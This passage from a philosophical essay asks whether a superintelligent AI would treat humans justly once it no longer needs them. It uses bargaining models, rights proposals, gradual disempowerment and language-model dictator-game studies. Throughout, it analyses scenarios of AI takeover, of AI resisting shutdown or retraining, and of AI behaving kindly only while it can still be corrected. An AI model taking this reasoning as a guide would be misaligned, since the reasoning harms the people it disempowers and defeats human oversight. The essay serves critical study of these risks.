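In the next case, the AI is too strong to punish, but people can move to neighbouring areas controlled by equally strong rivals. If the AI takes everything, people leave and it loses what they would have produced. A patient AI therefore takes only part of their output. The rivals protect people only by giving them somewhere to go, so the AI's restraint depends on the value of what humans produce.

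Thompson then considers a case in which people cannot leave. He borrows the economist Mancur Olson's idea that a ruler with a secure monopoly has an "encompassing interest" in his subjects' output. If the AI takes everything people have, they produce less the next year, so it gains more by taxing them.

The same condition governs both cases. Let S be what the AI gets by taking everything now, *s* what it gets in each later period if it does, and T what it gets in every period by taking a moderate share. If *δ* is the weight it puts on the next period compared with the present one, restraint pays when

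*δ*(S − *s*) ≥ S − T.

This is the same threshold as in the repeated game with Hume's creatures, except that lost output replaces resistance. Suppose S is 10 and T is 4.

| What the AI gets each period after taking everything (*s*) | Weight on the next period needed for restraint |
|---|---|
| 1 | At least 0.67 |
| 3 | At least 0.86 |
| 4 | 1, which is out of reach |
| 5 | No weight is enough |

Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, because a digital system can be backed up and has no natural lifespan. He concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if enforcement, exit and patience all fail at once. But he assumes that ruined humans are always worth less to the AI than taxed ones, which rules out the last two rows. An AI that could put its own machines on the land it seized might get 5 per period from them. It would then have no reason for restraint, and the more patient it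 was, the more it would gain from taking everything. Exit wouldn't help, since a rival with the same machines would have no reason to take people in.

In the last case, the AI has only one chance to deal with humans, so it has no stake in their future output. Thompson adapts Peter Leeson's work on trade with bandits in precolonial Africa. If people produce a surplus, the AI steals it, so they produce only enough to live on and offer to make more if the AI pays in advance. The AI may accept because it cannot steal zinc that nobody has mined yet. Suppose the zinc will be worth 5 to the AI on delivery and leaving humans alone is worth 3. The AI then pays in advance as long as it values later benefits at least 0.6 times as much as present ones. This depends on the AI being unable to force people to mine.

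Only the first and last of these cases end in trade. In the other two, the AI takes part of what people make and gives nothing back, so they lose in every period, like the villagers who pay tribute to raiders. Thompson accepts that slavery fits his model too. A patient slave-owning AI would provide healthcare and education if these raised output, and he thinks its self-interest would protect people from "gratuitous cruelty", but a farmer has the same reason to feed his ox. So the model gives reason to expect that a superintelligence might keep humans alive, but much less reason to expect justice.

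Thompson separately considers an AI that needs nothing from humans. He thinks it would have little reason to steal, although its activities might still harm people, who could then pay it to cause less harm. But an AI with no use for human labour could still want the land people live on, and people can pay it only with something it wants and cannot take.

### Does comparative advantage keep humans useful?

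Economists have a standard reason, *comparative advantage*, to expect that humans will always have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, illustrate it with a lawyer, Alice, who earns $1,000 an hour. She could do her own taxes in half an hour, faster than her accountant Betty, but she would lose $500 in fees. Betty charges $300, so Alice hires her. Betty has a comparative advantage in tax work because she gives up less than Alice does by doing it.

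Suppose an AI can make 100 units of A or 100 units of B in an hour, while a human can make 1 of A or 2 of B. The AI is far better at both. But each unit of B costs the AI 1 unit of A that it could have made instead, and costs the human only half a unit. At a price of 0.75 A per B, both gain from trade:

- The human spends an hour making 2 B and sells them for 1.5 A. He could have made only 1 A himself, so he gains 0.5 A.
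- The AI pays 1.5 A for goods that would have cost it 2 A to make, so it also gains 0.5 A.

The human also needs food, shelter and warmth, which take land and energy. If the land and energy that support his hour of work would yield the AI 10 A, the AI is 9.5 A worse off leaving them to him and trading than taking them. The human would accept any price above 0.5 A per B, but even at 0.5 A the AI would gain only 1 A from the trade. Even enslaving him would leave the AI worse off than taking the land and energy, because his whole output is worth only 2 A to it.

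The usual argument compares trading with someone to leaving him alone. Alice can hire Betty or not, but she can't take Betty's house and food. Once the AI can take the human's resources, it matters how much each of them can produce with those resources. The AI makes 10 A in a tenth of an hour, so the human's land and energy are enough to run it for that long. In that time it could also make 10 B, five times what the human makes in an hour. The AI therefore gets more B by using his resources itself, even though B is the task where he has the comparative advantage.

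Salib and Goldstein recognise this problem and imagine an AI whose only goal is to discover prime numbers. If it is short of computer chips, which people don't need to survive, it may hire people to look after its servers and save its chips for mathematics. If it is short of energy, it would do better to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". In the example, if a lack of spare chips meant that the AI could get only 0.2 A from the human's land and energy, it would gain a net 0.3 A by leaving them to him.

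They also suggest that trade with humans generally becomes more valuable to an AI as it becomes more powerful, because its time or computing power has better uses. But the resources that keep humans alive can become more valuable still. Suppose the AI becomes ten times better at making A and no better at making B. Getting two units of B from the human now saves it 20 A, so if it still gives him 1.5 A for an hour's work, its gain from that hour rises from 0.5 A to 18.5 A. But the land and energy that keep him alive would now yield the AI 100 A, so its net loss from restraint rises from 9.5 A to 81.5 A.

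Salib and Goldstein reply that a powerful AI might end the energy shortage, for instance by inventing fusion reactors, and then be limited by chips again. That would help if the AI eventually had more energy than it could use, but people who lost their food supply in the meantime could starve before the reactors were built.

The AI would also do better not to seize the land and energy if human resistance would make it lose more than 9.5 A for each hour's worth of these resources. In that case the human's power to do harm protects him, and his comparative advantage adds little.

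### Would rights for AI make peace pay?

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, propose that humans give advanced AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. They want AI systems to have something to lose from a war with humans, and they don't base the proposal on AI welfare.

Under present law, an AI system is its owner's property. If its goals differ from the owner's, the owner has reason to shut it down or retrain it, and a system that could foresee this would have reason to resist. Salib and Goldstein model the conflict as a prisoner's dilemma.

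| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up with 1,000. A contract not to attack would be useless, because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack. Salib and Goldstein also don't think that a right not to be shut down would solve the problem. Such a right disadvantages humans and gives them nothing in return, so an AI would expect them to withdraw it.

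Courts can enforce small contracts, however. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time, and make another trade the next day. In the model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 trades each side has gained more than the 5,000 it could have won by attacking.

An AI that has traded 1,667 times can keep what it has earned and still attack, so at every point it has to expect more from future trade than from war. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and say that including it would generally just increase the number of trades needed. But if each trade is worth 3 and counts for 0.999 times as much as the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3,000. To be worth more than an attack that gains 5,000, each trade has to count for more than 0.9994 times as much as the one before. This condition is easy to meet if the parties trade thousands of times a day, but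 hard if each trade takes a year.

Peace also requires trust, because even when trade is worth more than war, each side would rather attack if it expects the other to. If future trade is worth 6,000 to the AI, it does better to keep the peace only if it thinks the chance of a human attack is below one half. If trade is worth 10,000, that threshold rises to five in six. Salib and Goldstein think that granting rights early, while humans could still refuse them at little risk, would show AI systems that humans intend to cooperate.

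Some evidence suggests that trade has this effect between people. Salib and Goldstein cite research that found less religious conflict in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had a history of trading with each other, and other research that found countries are less likely to fight when they depend on each other economically. But in these cases neither side was about to stop needing the other.

### How long would the bargain last?

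Salib and Goldstein limit their claim to AI systems of moderate power. Humans can control weaker systems without a bargain, and a strong enough system would gain nothing from one. They expect the middle range to be wide, because an AI would grow too strong for it only when it could win a war with almost no losses and no longer benefited from human work.

The terms of peace could become much worse for humans before then. In one of their examples, a war would destroy 20 per cent of all resources and each side would have an even chance of winning. Each side could therefore expect 40 per cent from fighting and would prefer a settlement that gave it more. If the AI's chance of winning rose to 95 per cent, it could expect 76 per cent from fighting and humans only 4 per cent. A settlement could still benefit both, but the AI would accept nothing below 76 per cent. This is the division by threat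 advantage that Rawls and Barry objected to.

The bargain also weakens in advance if either side can foresee when humans will stop being useful. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that their peaceful outcome depends on neither side knowing in advance which trade will be the last. An AI that expects to need humans for ten more years could trade until then and attack afterwards. Humans who foresee this have a reason to attack first, while they can still win, and the AI has a reason to expect that attack.

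Salib and Goldstein suggest laws to keep AI systems in the middle range. These laws could forbid AI systems to improve themselves without human oversight or to buy weapons, and could stop them from getting better at tasks that humans still do best. Humans could also build a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if an AI attacked. These measures would give an AI more to lose and could help humans keep power over it, but humans can enforce them only while they still have that power.

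They accept that rights could backfire if an AI used its earnings to become too strong to need peace. They still think rights would reduce the danger on balance, since in their model a moderately powerful AI without rights attacks anyway. That conclusion depends on the model's assumption that war is the default. If humans could control such systems by other means, or if the systems' goals were close enough to human ones, giving them property might create a new danger.

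The model also treats humanity as a single player. An AI that needs engineers has reason to keep agreements with them, but no such reason to deal fairly with everyone else unless the engineers insist on it. The engineers can insist only up to the value of their own cooperation, as Gauthier's contractors can for the people they love.

### Losing influence without a war

Humans could lose their protection even if no AI attacked them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people steer them, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without human work and thought. Firms have to pay people, who then have money that firms want. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent of GDP.

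If AI replaces most human labour, people can no longer gain influence by threatening to strike, and they have less influence as consumers because households have less to spend. A state funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to care what its citizens want. Companies that keep humans in charge of decisions may lose business to those that don't. Kulveit and colleagues stress that nobody has to intend this result, because each step can make sense for whoever takes it.

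They distinguish an outcome in which people stay comfortable but lose their influence over what the economy produces from one in which people can't afford necessities because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. The earlier example shows how the second could happen without theft. The human earns 1.5 A for his hour's work, while the AI would pay up to 10 A for the land and energy that support that hour of work. If he rents them, he can no longer afford them. If he owns them, he could live well by renting them to the AI, but he would then depend entirely on others continuing to respect his property. Once his labour is worth so little, the AI would gain more by taking the land than by paying him rent.

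Salib and Goldstein's proposal does not prevent this. Contract and property rights for AI systems make violent seizure less attractive, but they also let AI systems buy what humans need. The two papers therefore disagree more about what trade protects than about trade itself. Trade can keep the peace as long as both sides gain from it, even as individually fair contracts shrink the share of the world that humans control.

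Oil states offer a partial comparison. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on AI use, argues that governments which live on oil revenue have little incentive to look after their people, and says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is not true of Saudi Arabia or Oman, where the government spends a good deal of the oil money on citizens but doesn't let them vote their rulers out. These two countries are better evidence that people lose influence than that they lose income when a state doesn't need their work. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remains one, but it still depends on its citizens' labour and taxes.

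Handing work over to AI need not lead to this result. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that people can depend on AI without being disempowered, since they can keep meaningful control without supervising every action. The danger to humanity's future, it argues, arises when people permanently lose the means to challenge decisions and revise the arrangements. That is a reason to secure those means while institutions still need people. But if Kulveit and colleagues are right, a constitution that guarantees human control will be harder to defend once the people it protects have no other leverage.

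### How far are humans from having nothing to offer?

AI companies may need human programmers much less within a few years. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the group's update for the first quarter of 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median forecast from late 2029 to mid-2028. A company could reach that point and still need its engineers, since it would only have to value them less than AI. People may also keep their jobs but lose their influence. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI alone, and that the work of these teams may drift away from human values even though humans take part in it.

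Kokotajlo's forecast covers only software, and AI depends on people much more for physical work. People mine the metals, build the chip factories and repair the power lines. If they all stopped, the machines would soon stop too, so an AI that destroyed humanity today would also destroy itself. This gives it a reason to keep people working, but not to treat them justly.

In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) proposes as a milestone the point at which a population of AI systems could survive, reproduce and grow indefinitely without humans. She considers this plausible within five to ten years. In the Asterisk debate *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, she says it is more likely than not within ten years, while Timothy B. Lee calls that timeline "pretty unlikely".

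AI systems that were barely self-sufficient would still lose a great deal if people stopped working, and might offer them something to keep working. Cotra also describes a much later stage, at which humans would be "worse than useless" for any physical goal. The gains from trade that Salib and Goldstein describe could last for part of the time between these stages, if humans didn't use up too much of what the AI was short of.

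Humans could also lose most of their protection well before the first stage. In the Asterisk debate, Cotra suggests asking how many people it takes to sustain a population of AI systems, and whether those people need expertise or can just follow the AI's directions. If it takes billions of people, an AI has reason to keep most of the world economy going. If it takes a hundred thousand who follow instructions and are easy to replace, none of them can demand much by threatening to stop work, and the AI doesn't need anyone else.

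## Would a Humean AI owe humans anything once it gained nothing from them?

Suppose the AI that bought the town's electricity now has robots to run the power station and guards that nobody can get past. No rival cares what happens to the town. The AI wants the land the town stands on and would lose nothing by taking it. Suppose also that the AI is Humean, meaning it regards rules of justice as binding only where they are useful. If it reasons about the townspeople as Hume reasoned about the weak creatures, it will conclude that it owes them no justice.

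That conclusion treats three questions as one: whether the AI has a reason to be just, whether observers would be right to call its conduct unjust, and whether the townspeople have a claim against it. An agent could act unjustly even if it had no reason to act otherwise, and it could act badly without violating anyone's claim.

| View | Does the AI have a reason to be just? | Is taking the land unjust? | Do humans have a claim? |
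|---|---|---|---|
| Hume | Only if it has a feeling that justice would satisfy | Only while a convention covers both sides | Only while that convention lasts |
| Gauthier | Only under an agreement it once had reason to make | Only if it breaks such an agreement | Only under such an agreement |
| Subject-centred justice | Disputed | Yes, if the AI can have duties | Yes |

Self-interest no longer gives the AI a motive to spare the town, so on Hume's view it would need some other desire or feeling to do so, such as the honest man's aversion to cheating. If it has none, Hume could no more persuade it to spare the town than he could persuade the sensible knave to be honest.

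It is harder to say what Hume's observers should think, because the people judging are now the weak party. On Sugden's reading, an obligation of justice consists of people's feelings about breaches of a customary rule. Townspeople who had traded with the AI for thirty years would resent the seizure and call it unjust, and no deeper fact could prove them wrong. Their great-grandchildren, who had always lived there by the AI's permission, might expect nothing better and call the next seizure cruel rather than unjust. However, by the standard Hume applied to the weak creatures, whose masters had no use for the rule, even the first seizure would be cruel but not unjust.

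Gauthier's theory gives the AI no reason to make a new agreement with people who have nothing to offer, but if the AI is a constrained maximizer, it may have a reason to keep an old one. Suppose that while it still needed the town, the AI promised never to take the land, and people worked for it only because they could tell it was sincere. It might still be rational for the AI to keep that promise after it no longer needs them.

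In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), Gauthier limited this by arguing that a rational agent carries out a plan only if she does better with it than she would have done without it. Suppose the town's work was worth 5 a year to the AI for twenty years, and that the AI then loses 2 a year by keeping its promise to leave the land alone. If it counts every year equally, its losses equal its gains after fifty years of keeping the promise. A promise to leave the town alone forever is worth making only if the AI gives each year less than about 0.983 times the weight of the year before. Patience therefore makes a permanent promise harder to justify, though it gave Thompson's AI a reason to tax people instead of ruining them.

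On a subject-centred view, the townspeople's claim rests on nothing that changed when the AI built its robots, so taking their land wrongs them as much as it would have before. This assumes that the AI can have duties. A flood that destroys the town does nobody an injustice, and neither does a machine that cannot understand what a claim is. Defenders of the view can disagree about whether the AI has a reason to leave the land alone. If one person's suffering gives everyone a reason, the AI has one even if it doesn't care. If reasons depend on what an agent cares about, the AI may have none, but taking the land is still unjust.

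### Habits that outlast their usefulness

Hume observed that people apply general rules beyond the cases that gave rise to them. This is how a sickness fund might come to cover members who can never contribute. Similarly, an AI might keep respecting human property out of habit after it no longer needed humans.

A Humean AI would keep respecting human property after it stopped gaining from humans only if it had learned a broad enough rule. It might have learned never to take what belongs to a human, or never to take from anybody who could make it regret the theft. While humans are useful and can retaliate, an AI would behave the same way under either rule, so nobody could tell from its record which one it had learned until humans were powerless.

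The habit must also survive reflection. People keep many habits because they never work out what they lose by them, but a powerful AI could easily do so. It would then have reason to stop respecting human property, unless it had come to value doing so for its own sake. *What might superintelligences value?*, an essay on Oxford University Press's blog (2015), mentions a common argument that a rational agent will resist changes to its desires, because its future self would otherwise stop pursuing its present goals. An AI that valued human property for its own sake might therefore protect that value when it redesigned itself. It would have to be careful, because a value with a 1 per cent chance of being lost at each redesign has only a 13 per cent chance of lasting through 200 redesigns.

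In Hume's account, sympathy similarly changes people who first kept the rules of justice out of self-interest. An AI without sympathy would need another way to change. Even if it did change, Hume's *Enquiry* implies that it would be following a custom that no longer bound it.

### The chance of meeting a stronger agent

An AI stronger than everyone on earth might still one day meet a more powerful AI, perhaps one built by another civilisation. It would then be in the position of Hume's creatures, too weak to resist. If the stronger AI would treat it better for having spared humans, it has a selfish reason to spare them now.

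Suppose the AI must give up 1 per cent of its resources to leave humans alone, and it sees a 5 per cent chance of meeting an agent that could take everything it has. Sparing humans is then worthwhile only if it raises the chance that the stronger agent will spare the AI by more than 20 percentage points. If the AI must give up only 0.1 per cent, the threshold falls to 2 percentage points. These figures ignore discounting, which would weaken the argument if the meeting were far off. The argument therefore works best when the AI is very rich and humans need very little.

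The stronger agent would also have to find out how the AI had treated humans and care about it. It might not care, or might prefer an AI that had used all its resources productively. It might care because it feared meeting something stronger still and wanted a reputation for sparing those who spare others. But an agent that knew it was the strongest would have no such fear. If the agent just below it knew this, that agent would gain nothing from mercy either, and the same reasoning would apply at each level down to the AI's treatment of humans. The argument for mercy therefore works only if every agent remains unsure whether something stronger exists and will judge it by this standard.

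This argument gives a Humean AI a reason to be just only because it identifies another way in which justice could be useful to the AI. Humans would get only as much as a stronger agent was likely to check, which might mean survival on a reserve. Most humans still eat meat, although they have had a similar argument for sparing animals for as long as they have imagined gods or visitors from other planets.

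### Would the AI be bound by humanity?

Hume would still expect humans to be gentle with creatures too weak to resist them, but his reason for this may not apply to an AI. In the *Treatise*, he says sympathy begins when one person sees signs of a feeling in another's face or voice and forms an idea of that feeling. The idea then becomes so vivid that it turns into the feeling itself, which happens more easily the more alike the two people are. An AI could recognise distress better than any human without ever coming to feel it. It would then know that humans were suffering but have no motive to help them.

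The AI might not have a duty to do anything about it either, since Hume's duties of humanity depend on what is normal for a species. If AI systems normally cared about people, one that didn't would be defective by the standard of its kind. If none of them cared, there would be no such standard, and people could judge the AI only by a human standard.

Developers might train an AI to care about people. Such care would resemble what Hume calls humanity in that it needn't depend on a convention. The Oxford University Press essay argues that a superintelligence could be reliably friendly only if it knew from its own experience what it is like to have goals that others can thwart and experiences that can be distressing. Such understanding is close to Hume's sympathy, although an agent could use it to manipulate people.

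Perhaps reason could restrain a machine that lacked sympathy. In *The Future Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Humans and Human Rights*, Livingston and Risse (2019) ask what superintelligent machines and humans would owe each other, and they consider both Hume and Immanuel Kant. If Hume is right that reason doesn't choose an agent's goals, a machine could be far more intelligent than any human and still be indifferent to people. Kant, however, derived morality from reason itself. Livingston and Risse describe his principle as a test of whether an action would still be possible if everybody did it. Stealing fails the test because there would be no property if everybody stole. A superintelligence that reasoned this way might leave the town alone without feeling anything for the people in it, and might do so more consistently than humans would.

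A Humean AI could try to pass this test with the narrower principle of stealing only from those too weak to resist. If everyone followed it, the strong could still have secure property, so theft would not destroy the institution it relies on. A Kantian would answer that the townspeople are rational beings, whom nobody may treat merely as obstacles. This answer would also protect Hume's creatures, but it relies on the worth of rational beings as well as on the test, and the AI would have to recognise that worth.

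Livingston and Risse also draw on Scanlon, who thinks that valuable things call for certain responses. A superintelligence might see that human minds deserve respect even though its own mind is far more powerful. Yet people recognize the remarkable abilities of many animals and still give them very little respect.

The Oxford University Press essay raises a worry for anyone who hopes Kant is right. If all rational agents ended up with the same values, those values might not favour humans. An AI built to be friendly might discover some higher purpose and set humans aside with regret. An AI that kept its original desires would be safer, if its makers had given it the right ones.

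### Language models and powerless recipients

At least one developer, Anthropic, says it wants its AI to care about the people it deals with and the people its actions affect. It states this aim in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, where it also acknowledges that its training methods are imperfect and that a model could end up with mistaken values. The constitution is therefore evidence of what Anthropic wants, but only the models' behaviour can show whether it has succeeded.

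Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues tested this kind of behaviour in *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025) by giving eight language models ten wordings of the dictator game and running each wording ten times. Most models tended to give half, well above the human average of 28 per cent. Grok, Gemini and Llama often gave more than half, and Qwen kept more than the others. Some results depended on trivial details. For example, Gemini gave far more when the amount was in "BTC" than in "Bitcoin".

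Models that reason at length before answering give less. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, ran the game 100 times with each of eight models or settings.

| Models compared | Average share given without extended reasoning | Average share given with it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 49.6% | 42.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 47.3% | 29.7% |
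| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 48.8% | 27.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, standard and extended thinking | 41.0% | 32.1% |

The reasoning models were still about as generous as people or more so, but o1 gave nothing in 16 of its 100 trials. This is some reason to doubt that a habitually generous model will stay generous when it reflects, but it is weak evidence about later systems, because developers can also train a model to reason in ways that lead it to be kind.

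*What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a recipient's power affects how language models divide money. In one game, the recipient could refuse the model's offer, but the model would then keep the whole pot. In another, the model divided the pot in two and the recipient chose which part to take. Most models offered about half in both games. Google's Gemma 3 offered about half when the recipient could choose and nothing when the recipient was powerless. Hume's argument about justice would allow that, but he also expected humanity to lead the powerful to treat such beings gently, which Gemma 3 did not do.

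Even the equal offers may not come from anything like humanity. When asked to explain an offer of 40 per cent, Microsoft's Phi 4 answered that people commonly accept offers of 40 to 50 per cent. That would matter in an ultimatum game, but here the model would have lost nothing if its offer had been refused. It seems to have repeated what it had read about a different game. Cook and colleagues also found that Mistral Small 3.1 recommended giving almost nothing when it advised the divider, but gave more than 40 per cent when it played the divider itself. Offers moved towards zero when the researchers presented the same payoffs as a currency trade. That result is less troubling, because it isn't unkind for a trader to refuse a bank a pointless discount.

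If Hume is right that sympathy depends on similarity, an AI might care more about other AIs than about people. Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, tested this with an ultimatum game. Gemma 3 offered humans about 24 percentage points less than it offered another AI, while a DeepSeek model offered humans about 27 points more. Average offers ranged from 7.5 per cent of the pot for GPT-5 mini to 67.9 per cent for Llama 3.2. Four of the six models offered a smaller share as the pot grew from $10 to $10,000. No real money was at stake.

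People can easily change how much a model gives, whatever makes it give. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B gave 46.4 per cent under a neutral prompt, 49.1 per cent when the prompt called it generous and 22.1 per cent when the prompt called it selfish. The researchers then identified patterns inside the model that differed between the generous and selfish prompts. Strengthening the generous pattern moved the model's offers towards an equal split, and reversing it moved them towards zero. Changing this pattern also affected how much the model entrusted to a partner in another game, which suggests that the pattern governs something more general than one learned answer. Feelings, or something that functions like them, can also affect giving. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), reasoning models gave more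 in a dictator game after the researchers induced sadness.

None of these models had any power over anyone. They divided imaginary money they could not have spent, while their developers could retrain them or switch them off. A model that cares about people may behave the same in every such test as one that acts as if it cares only while people can retrain it, just as the two rules about property fit every transaction. The tests also measure only how much a model gives. A far more powerful AI would have to decide whether to leave people the land and energy they already have, when it could use them for something else.

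Anthropic's constitution cannot close this gap. It describes the character Anthropic wants for models it still oversees, and success with those models wouldn't show that the same methods work on a system nobody can correct. A later developer could also choose a different character.

### Is a kind master enough?

Even if training succeeded completely, humans would still depend on the AI's goodwill. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, thinks this alone would be a disaster. He takes his picture of the future from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who said in 1970 that humans might survive at the computers' sufferance and, if they were lucky, become their pets. Sparrow applies Pettit's account of domination, on which even a pet that is free to roam the house is dominated, because it has that freedom only as long as its owner allows it.

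Sparrow argues that power is compatible with freedom only if the people subject to it can contest its decisions and stop it when its reasons don't convince them. Citizens can overthrow a government as a last resort, but nobody could overthrow a superintelligence. Even a friendly AI that interfered with people only for their own good, or asked them what they wanted and then did it, could listen to every complaint and still do as it liked.

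Sparrow also argues that people would be unfree even if the AI were guaranteed never to want to harm anyone, because it could still harm them if it did want to. They would be safe from domination only if its design made such a desire impossible. Without such a limit, they would have good reason to flatter the AI and avoid displeasing it, as pets do with their owners. But Sparrow doubts that anyone could impose this limit on a superintelligence, or that something so limited would be a genuine agent. Fixing the AI's motives would also be dangerous if its idea of human interests turned out to be wrong.

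Sparrow nevertheless allows that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets, though he calls this prospect a threat and not a promise. One possible reply imagines that people had to live under one of two AI systems they could not resist. The first cares about them and always will. The second doesn't care about them, but they have a right against it that nobody can enforce. Almost anyone would choose the first, because if the second AI took their land, the right would give them only a justified complaint. On a subject-centred view, they would have the same right under the first AI, so they would lose nothing by choosing it.

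The right would still affect how a kind AI behaved. An AI that cared only about people's welfare might move the town to safer ground against the residents' will, as the crew in Ridge's example moved the people they wanted to save. An AI that also believed the residents had a claim to their land would let them stay. Sparrow would say that the AI dominated them in both cases, since it could change its mind. But people are much better off than pets if they can refuse an AI's help and it respects their refusal.

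This reply depends on the AI's kindness being secure, and nobody yet knows how to secure it or how to check that it is secure. The reply is also stronger once an irresistible AI exists, because people then have more to gain from its kindness than from a right they can't enforce. Until someone builds one, people can still refuse to create a master at all, which is why Sparrow thinks they should reconsider the research.
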